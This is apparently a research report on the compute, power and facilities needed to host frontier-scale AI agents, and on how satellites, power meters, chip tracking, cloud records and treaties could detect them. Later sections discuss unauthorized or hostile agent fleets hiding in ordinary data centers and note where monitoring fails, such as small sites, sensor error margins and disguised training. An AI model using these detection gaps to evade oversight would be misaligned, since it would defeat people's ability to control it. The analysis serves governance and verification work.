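A GB300 rack uses as much power as 30 ordinary racks and can't spread that load around the room. Even with a cooling unit that releases the heat indoors, the rack would use most of the power and cooling capacity of a small data center. Most ordinary server rooms therefore can't host rack-scale systems, but many could host one or two air-cooled servers.

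### Which buildings can be converted

Racks are easiest to install in data centers that already have liquid cooling, including many new AI sites and some supercomputing centers. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks fit into existing liquid-cooled facilities. But a site designed for 135 kW racks would have to install fewer Vera Rubin racks or add power, since each draws about 70% more.

Large air-cooled data centers and some factories are candidates for conversion because they already have a large electricity supply. They would need heavier circuits, pipes, coolant distribution units and outdoor cooling equipment, and possibly stronger floors. An office building with a small electricity connection would also need the utility to install a larger one, which could take longer than the work inside the building.

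The cost depends mainly on how much of the necessary power and cooling equipment a building already has. For new construction, Epoch AI estimates $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power for buildings, land, and electrical and cooling equipment. At that rate, the facility for one GB300 rack costs roughly $1.6 million, on top of around $3.5 million for computing hardware. Converting an existing building could cost less because the shell and some of the power equipment are already there. But Donnellan and colleagues warn that major upgrades to old data centers can be expensive, or impossible without interrupting the services they run.

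Conversion times also vary. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI. The company used a former factory in Memphis, so it did not have to construct a new building, and it had unusual amounts of money and urgency. Donnellan and colleagues report long equipment lead times across the industry, so a smaller operator may wait months for equipment alone.

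More buildings will soon be able to host dense racks. Uptime Institute (2026) found that 70% of operators plan high-density construction or upgrades within a year. However, many of these projects are for ordinary business software and may stay far below 100 kW per rack.

Newer servers are becoming harder to install in ordinary rooms. 2CRSi lists the eight-chip Rubin server at about 24 kW and says it requires liquid cooling. If Nvidia's later servers do too, people who want the newest chips will need liquid-cooling equipment even for a single server. But existing B300 and H200 servers will still work. A model too large for one B300 server could run on two, which would together draw 29 kW, about as much as six or seven ordinary racks.

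## How many facilities can host such models, and who owns them

Epoch AI's public database of the world's largest AI data centers lists 96 sites, each of which could run very large numbers of agents. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips to hold about 300,000 copies of Kimi K3. Each copy would need a group of 8 or 16 chips, which is just big enough to store the model, and a single site can contain tens of thousands of these groups.

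### The largest sites

Epoch AI treats nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, as one data center if they share an operator or hardware owner. The 96 sites it counts have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overhead. By comparison, New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW. The table lists the five sites with the most computing power.

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
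|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | Below 473 MW |

By the earlier estimate, 100,000 Kimi K2.6 agents with long contexts need 5.5 MW of IT power. The listed sites average 157 MW, so nearly any that is already operating could host those agents on a small part of its hardware.

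Far fewer sites could host a million K3 agents. In LMSYS's test, eight GB300s ran 48 agents. At that rate, a million agents need about 167,000 GB300s and 360 MW of IT power. The five sites with the most power all exceed 360 MW. The other 91 have 11.2 GW in total, so at most 31 of them can reach 360 MW. That means between 5 and 36 sites could host a million agents, and better-tuned software would increase that number.

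Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The first version had 13 sites, all in the United States, and covered about 15%. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported more than 60 sites and 27% coverage by July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44% coverage for September. Much of this growth came from wider searching, so the rise from 13 to 96 sites is a poor measure of how fast companies are building.

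If 15.1 GW powers 46% of the world's AI compute, the rest uses about 18 GW, assuming similar chips. That would be about 350 sites of 50 MW each, or 3,200 sites of 5.5 MW each. The true number is unknown because some of the remaining compute is in large sites missing from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it may not have found every large one that has opened since.

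### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Most of Google's compute was in its own TPUs.

"Owned" has a loose meaning here. Epoch AI counts rented chips as owned by the cloud company that supplies them, even if a developer such as OpenAI uses them. Outside investors may also own part of a site through a joint venture.

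OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI's rented capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later, and lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as its main suppliers. Anthropic's largest known site, New Carlisle, belongs to Amazon.

In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal transferred the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to a different developer without moving any chips. At many other sites, such arrangements are secret, so outsiders know the building and its owner but not whose models run there.

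Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-resourced developers had at the end of 2025. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | Google |
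| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 1 million | Meta |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | xAI |

Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but installation takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of this operating capacity, and the labs at Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may account for as much as another 5%. Together, the five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

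Epoch AI (2026) notes that much of Google's compute is unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents it out or needs it for other products. Meta uses many of its GPUs to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Other companies run open-weight models or systems that generate images and video. Some of this hardware could store a frontier-scale model if its owner used it for that purpose.

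### Counting the smallest hosts

K3 fits on 8 GB300s or 16 GB200s. Epoch AI's chip sales data put the number sold by the end of 2025 at about 1.5 million GB300s and 1.9 million GB200s:

1,500,000 ÷ 8 + 1,900,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 306,000 groups.

At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, these two types make up 8.5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. The count therefore leaves out more than half of the world's AI compute, including H200s, AMD's chips and Google's TPUs, which could hold many more copies. The count is also a year old. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 TPUs, according to Epoch AI. If these have the same 192 GB of memory as Ironwood chips, and operators use 16 per copy, they could hold another 50,000 copies.

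The figure of 306,000 is a ceiling for the GB200s and GB300s because it assumes that all of them are switched from their current work to running K3. Some had not yet been installed. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips can take months more to start running in a data center.

Facilities that are already running are in high demand. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. Large sites still have some spare capacity, using only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, partly because of idle time. But anyone who wanted to host K3 would usually have to outbid another customer or take over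 chips already in use.

There are also far fewer sites than groups. At 72 per rack, the 3.4 million chips fill about 47,000 racks. A site with as much compute as Colossus 2, using only GB300s, would have about 445,000 chips and could host 55,000 copies of K3. Eight sites of that size could hold all the GB200s and GB300s in the count.

The number of buildings with enough hardware for K3 could be from a few dozen to many thousands, depending on how the racks are spread among them. Sales figures are not enough to determine the number.

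### Smaller clouds, universities and national clusters

About a fifth of the world's AI compute, or 4 million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners other than the five hyperscalers, Chinese companies and xAI. These owners include CoreWeave and smaller cloud companies, universities, national laboratories and businesses that run their own servers. One copy of K3 takes 32 H100s or 16 GB200s, which is 32 to 40 H100-equivalents, so this group could host roughly 100,000 copies.

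*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the best public survey of individual clusters, but it is now out of date. It covers 500 systems up to early 2025, which by its own estimate made up only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Companies owned 80% of the computing power in the dataset, up from 40% in 2019. The public sector's share fell below 20%, although government laboratories had owned some of the most powerful machines a few years before.

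The survey also leaves out small systems by design. A system qualified only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started operating. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cutoff was about 2,000 H100s. A university cluster with 1,900 H100s would not qualify, even though it could hold 59 copies of K3.

This cutoff makes sense for a study of training, because clusters below it cannot train a frontier model. But it also excludes the machines that make the minimum footprint for hosting hard to count. Epoch AI's newer database has a similar gap, and Epoch's researchers warn that sites below 100 MW could together hold a large amount of compute.

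Another approach is to start with the number of data centers. The Taipei Times (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the United States had 5,427 data centers of all kinds in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country. In the Uptime Institute survey, 13% of data centers had at least one rack drawing 50 kilowatts or more. If American sites are typical, about 700 of them have such a rack.

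Thousands more facilities could probably power a single B300 server, but most don't have the chips. The figure of 700 suggests that there are several times as many suitable buildings as sites in Epoch AI's database, though it is not a count of K3 hosts, because a dense rack may contain ordinary processors.

### The United States, China and other countries

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Pilz and colleagues found similar shares in early 2025, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

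China has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of its computing power because many of the chips in China are slower. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the customs data, puts China's share of the chips at 18%. Memory matters more than speed for hosting models, and Huawei's chips have a lot of memory for their speed. The Ascend 910C has about 168 GB per H100-equivalent of computing power, compared with 115 GB for a GB300. China's share of the world's capacity to store models is therefore probably between 10% and 18%.

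One of China's largest known AI sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

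Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 MW, or 18% of Colossus 2's. Horinger has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power because its chips deliver less than half as much computing per watt. The site could hold about 6,600 copies of K3 at 16 chips each, if the software supported them. By Cottier and Bye's estimate, Horinger has 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so about 800,000 are elsewhere.

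The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans a larger project in Inner Mongolia, where it would install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips for inference, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. Each chip has 144 GB of memory, so eight could hold one copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the site could hold about 20,000 copies. The schedule depends on how quickly Huawei can make the chips.

Public data is weaker for China than for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters but treats them as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

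The remaining 18% of the world's AI compute is in other countries. The largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's database is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It has 473 MW of IT power, which ranks fifth in the world. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have agreements with the United States to build frontier AI data centers.

Hosting may spread further than training. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) explains that companies have a reason to run models near their users, since distance adds delay, but can train them almost anywhere. An American company's foreign sites are subject to local law, so a US government that wanted to turn off every copy of a model might need help from several other governments, even if American companies owned all the chips.

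### Chips with no recorded location

Epoch AI's ownership data does not track where chips are, even legally bought ones, and smuggling widens this gap in the data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

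The estimate combines two kinds of evidence. The researchers used indictments and news reports to count chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They also estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips in China and how many chips each sold. The two methods gave similar results, about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Neither is precise, because nobody knows what share of smuggling comes to light, and the model uses a range of about 10% to 80%.

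One unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reporting cited by Epoch AI says that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have reached China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found another mismatch in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

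The number of smuggled chips is small compared with the world total but much larger than the minimum needed to host a frontier model. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in two years. They could hold about 14,000 copies of K3 even if all of them were H100s, and many were newer chips with more memory. Brookings notes that ordinary data center GPUs are portable enough to smuggle, whereas a Cerebras wafer is much harder to steal.

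Smuggled chips account for much of the difference between estimates of China's share. Epoch AI's ownership data, which excludes smuggled chips, gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's computing power. Adding the 3% from smuggled chips brings China's share close to the 10% in the customs-based data. Neither estimate includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Chips that no longer appear in official records are not necessarily running. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting China's approval to import them. If the report is right, those chips could host 37,500 copies of K3, but only once they were installed in servers and supplied with power.

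### Whether concentration is rising

The largest owners, the five US hyperscalers, increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The US share is also rising, from 72% of all compute acquired since 2022 to 78% of compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

China is unlikely to reverse this with its own chips in the next few years. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. The gap in memory should be much smaller, at about 11 to 1, so China's ability to store models may hold up better than its share of computing power.

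Use is also becoming more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In a scenario from Epoch AI, their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, which would raise their share from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years and roughly 80% within five. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, since growth that fast would require enormous spending. Anthropic was planning to buy many TPUs in 2026, and such purchases could lower the hyperscalers' share of ownership without spreading compute more widely.

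Companies are building more sites as well as bigger ones, so individual sites do not seem to be taking a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. Global capacity doubles about every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled at the same rate since August 2024. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the 16 million that may have been running worldwide.

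The amount of hardware outside the five largest owners grew in 2025, even as those five increased their share of the total. The world's stock tripled that year, from about 6.7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. If the other owners had 37% at the start of the year, as they did in early 2024, their holdings grew from 2.5 million H100-equivalents to 5.8 million, or 29% of the total, by the end. The number of K3 copies they could hold therefore more than doubled.

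## What an outside observer can detect

Epoch AI built its database of 96 sites mostly from news reports, satellite images and public permits, which anyone can check without the owner's help. These sources work well for very large sites. Electricity, sales, cloud and network records can reveal smaller installations, but utilities, manufacturers and cloud companies hold those records. An outsider usually needs their cooperation or a government's authority to see them.

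### Satellite images and permits

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories in satellite images by a combination of three features: rectangular cooling units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; a row of backup diesel generators along its side; and a nearby substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They confirmed that they had found the site by comparing its new buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

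The cooling equipment also gives an estimate of the site's size. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its dimensions, and the number and size of its fans. The researchers then calculate

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit for the same equipment lists a water flow that converts to about 212 MW. The cooling system also has to remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building could support between 175 and 210 MW of IT power.

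Few estimates are this accurate. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's results with another figure, such as one based on the number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same figures, so errors at new sites could be larger. It thinks 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, it got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

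Permits provide a partly independent check on a site's power capacity. In the United States, backup generators normally require an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. Owners often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI estimated each building's total power at 147 MW, based on six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW. Some local governments don't publish permits, and a permit for a future building may describe plans that later change.

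Estimating computing power adds another source of error, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For Huawei's site at Horinger, the upper end of the 90% interval for computing power is almost four times the lower end, reflecting uncertainty about both the chips and the electrical power.

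Some large sites are hard to assess from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. If a building held 20,000 Trainium3s, with 144 GB each, it could store 1,250 copies of Kimi K3 at 16 chips per copy. Epoch AI expects this type of building to become less practical as chips draw more power. Its database also misses many sites below 100 MW.

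### Why smaller sites look ordinary

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, compares ways to enforce an international agreement on AI and examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. The table gives its estimates for sites that use H100s.

| Computing power | Electricity | Typical cooling | Where else similar equipment appears |
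|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | A few air conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings no larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so an array of towers next to a building this small would be unusual. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive equipment outside.

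The best evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies buildings in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its test set and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. That is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

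The 10 MW cutoff also represents more computing power with each new generation of chips. Supermicro's plan for 16 Vera Rubin racks allows 5 MW for the whole site, and those racks have about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s. A 10 MW site with the newest hardware would therefore have around 20,000 H100-equivalents.

### Electricity records

Connecting a large data center to the grid creates records long before the site opens. Epoch AI has used a US grid operator's announcements of new customers as a source, and notes that even sites that start on their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually.

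Once a site is running, its utility knows how much electricity it uses but not necessarily what for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Smelters, chemical plants, hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines can have similar demand. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. An investigator with access to utility records could check a few thousand customers of this size one by one.

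A single GB200 rack, which draws about 120 kW, is much harder to find. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers use more than 100 kW, and millions of other businesses are in the same range. An eight-chip B300 server, which can hold K3, draws only 14.5 kW, so it would rarely be noticeable in the electricity bill for a whole building.

Changes in power demand over the day can narrow the search a little. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the power industry's experience with AI, explains that training keeps thousands of accelerators near full power for days or months, so in hourly records it looks like a steady industrial load. Inference demand varies with the number and length of requests. But agents that worked around the clock would probably use power more steadily than a chatbot whose users sleep at night, so in hourly data they could look more like training.

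### Telling training from inference

More frequent power measurements can better distinguish training from inference. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Power rises and falls with each cycle. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive at different times and the batch keeps changing. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) notes that earlier measurements found distinct power patterns for prefill and decode, but these phases overlap when a site serves many users.

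In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether they could detect the training rhythm using a meter on a whole facility. Their program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a peak that persists from piece to piece, even if it gradually moves. A slow or overheated chip can shift the peak by delaying every cycle. When the rhythm drifted slightly, their program found all of the training runs, while a simpler test for a fixed frequency found only 59%.

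The program detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no effort to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings per second, many more than ordinary billing records contain. At that false-alarm rate, an inference site under constant observation would trigger about three false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to combine many windows before acting. When operators tried to disguise training, the program still detected the strongest disguise tested at least 87% of the time over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computation.

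All these results come from simulations. The researchers took their model of training from earlier work and built the inference model themselves, so the false-alarm rate at a real data center could be quite different. Some other machinery also runs in regular cycles, which the program could mistake for training.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses real measurements, but from only one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and measured the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other types of work. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen. The largest model tested had 21 billion parameters, and the method requires a probe on the hardware.

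A population of hostile agents would mostly be doing inference, as ordinary chatbots do, so even a perfect classifier for distinguishing training from inference would label both as inference. It could reveal an AI training a successor at a site whose operator claimed only to serve customers, but it could not identify which model was running or who had authorized it.

### Chip sales and locations

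Sales records can account for hardware that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the company that bought them. These appear to be H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's count in that unit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips with no known owner. They use that figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could hold about 31,000 copies of K3, although the chips would almost certainly not all be in one place.

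Knowing who bought chips does not establish where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes recording where chips are and then making sure they stay there. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras, which would require no new technology. Alternatively, servers around the world could confirm a chip's approximate location by sending it signals and timing its replies. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes a round trip of 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometers away. This method requires better security than most current chips have.

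Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. Three companies produce nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Governments could therefore follow each new chip from the factory. Tracking is less effective for the millions of chips already sold, and neither type of location check would cover chips missing from the records when tracking began.

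### Cloud providers' records

Cloud companies can observe very small installations that satellites can't. Hyperstack's test of K3 used 32 H100s, which together cost $64 an hour, or about $46,000 a month if run continuously. The provider knows which account rented the chips, who paid and how long they ran. These records are fairly concentrated, since five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

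How much a provider knows about a customer's work depends on the service. A company that hosts a model for its customers processes the text of every request and can look for suspicious behavior. A company that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer has loaded, though it can measure how busy the chips are. Organizations that run their own servers have no outside provider to keep these records.

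Using the records for oversight would require rules about what providers must collect and report. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would make compute providers verify their customers' identities, as banks do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that cloud providers report violations on their own hardware, because a provider should be able to notice a violation sooner than an international inspector could. If a provider failed to report a violation it should have noticed, that would be evidence that it was involved.

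### Network traffic

An AI model can do an enormous amount of work while sending very little data. By the earlier estimate, one GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 can write 400,000 tokens per second. At about 4.7 bytes of text per token, this comes to

400,000 × 4.7 ≈ 1.9 MB per second,

or 15 megabits per second, about as much as one 4K video stream. Requests with eight times as much input as output would bring another 15 MB per second into the building, which an ordinary business fiber connection can carry.

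Agents may use more bandwidth. If the software that manages an agent runs elsewhere and sends the full context with every step, a 128,000-token context adds about 0.6 MB of traffic per step. A rack that handled 140 such steps per second would receive 84 MB per second. The web pages and files that agents download could easily contain more data than the text of their reasoning, so traffic volume depends more on what the agents do online than on how many there are.

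Copying the model produces a more noticeable burst of data. K2.6's files total 595 GB, as much data as the text a rack outputs in 3.7 days at full speed. Data centers also move other files of this size, so a monitor would need to know where the weights are stored and who has permission to copy them.

Training across several sites needs far more bandwidth than hosting because the sites have to exchange updates to the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips. This would leave hosting almost unaffected, because the group could still send and receive text, but the group could not efficiently join a larger training run.

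The destination of traffic can be more informative than its volume, at least for agents that depend on a commercial model. Bollinger and colleagues' "inference chokepoint" relies on this.

### How visible a fleet of agents would be

The table shows the estimated hardware needed for fleets of different sizes if each fleet is in one place. The K2.6 estimates assume that each GB200 rack runs 2,850 active agents, with 128,000 tokens of context per agent. IT power includes 14% for other equipment. The K3 estimates are based on LMSYS's test, in which eight GB300s ran 48 coding agents.

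| Active agents | GB200 racks for K2.6 | H100-equivalents for K2.6 | IT power for K2.6 | IT power for K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 180 | 0.14 MW | 0.36 MW |
| 10,000 | 4 | 720 | 0.55 MW | 3.6 MW |
| 100,000 | 36 | 6,500 | 4.9 MW | 36 MW |
| 1 million | 351 | 63,000 | 48 MW | 360 MW |

Each K2.6 agent would generate about 12 tokens per second, or perhaps 36 with speculative decoding, and each K3 agent about 11. The K2.6 figures are somewhat optimistic, because the memory overheads described earlier could raise them by about a fifth. The K3 figures come from a measurement on one small installation, and better software would probably lower them.

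Ten thousand K2.6 agents would be very hard to detect from outside because their site, including cooling, would draw 0.7 to 0.8 MW, about as much as a large commercial building. At 12 tokens per second each, they could write 10 billion tokens a day, enough for around 500,000 of the earlier sample coding tasks, not counting the time spent reading. A single rack could serve all of them if they waited for tools as often as in the earlier example.

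A million K2.6 agents would need a site of 58 to 67 MW, well above the size at which satellites can reliably detect one. But Epoch AI's database misses many sites of this size, so an observer would have to search for the site specifically.

Locating a data center does not show what is running inside it. A million unauthorized agents could be working in a data center listed in public databases, using capacity that everyone assumes is serving customers. Satellite images and power bills would look normal, and only records from inside the site could reveal the agents.

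### What verification would require

Most research on verification concerns treaties between governments, which would need to check each other's AI projects without exposing trade or military secrets. Baker and colleagues, several of them at the RAND Corporation, describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle check compliance on its own, and using several would guard against the failure of any one.

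| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Records of what each chip has done | Unsolved security problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | Suitable devices still need development and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | A check on whether declared work accounts for all chip use | Margins of error |
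| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Information from spying and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Satellite images are not one of the six. Baker and colleagues treat them as a useful but less robust supplement.

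Baker and colleagues' plan covers work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. They acknowledge that deploying a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale, and that small deployments could fall within the sensors' margins of error. At a site with as much computing power as Colossus 2 and only GB300s, a 1% error would be about 4,450 chips. At the rate in LMSYS's test, those chips could run almost 27,000 K3 agents. Small deployments also involve few people, which makes whistleblowers and interviews less dependable. They think chip features and network taps might still work at this scale, but both need substantial development first.

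*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that governments could not verify rules about data center computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One plan for doing so would put special monitoring hardware in data centers and build a separate facility, inspected by all sides, to analyze the results confidentially. Without cooperation, according to the paper, a country can learn only broad facts about another's activities, such as its investments in computing and power. The paper also assumes that verification must include small data centers, because developers may learn to train large models across many of them.

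### Thresholds in proposed agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a much lower threshold than Baker and colleagues do. It covers any group of linked or co-located AI chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB of memory in total. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of each cluster's location, chips and connections. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

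The drafters chose this size mainly to prevent training. By their estimate, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit on training computation. Few individuals own that many, since together they cost around $500,000 in 2025. The 16-H100 limit is less suited to preventing hosting, as the earlier memory figures show.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Memory | Models it can hold as published | Covered by the draft |
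|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H200 | 8 | 1,128 GB | Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4-Pro | No |
| 16 × H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB | Kimi K3 | Yes, because of memory |
| 8 × B300 | About 20 | 2,304 GB | Kimi K3 | Yes |
| GB200 NVL72 | 180 | 13.4 TB | Kimi K3 | Yes |

Any cluster that keeps all of K3's published weights in accelerator memory would need more than the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB, so the treaty would cover it. A cluster within the limit could hold a model of up to about 2.2 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each, with 10% of the memory set aside. A server with eight H200s could hold K2.6 and the caches of around 90 agents with long contexts without appearing on the register. Four linked Mac Studios have over 2 TB of memory, but it is unclear whether they would count, because the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex.

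The drafters say that their plan focuses on training and that controlling inference would require more intrusive measures. They also say the threshold may have to fall, for example to 8 H100-equivalents. Other proposals set higher thresholds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* would require licenses at 10^17 operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* at 10^18, or roughly 1,000. In GB200 racks, 1,000 H100-equivalents could run about 16,000 K2.6 agents.

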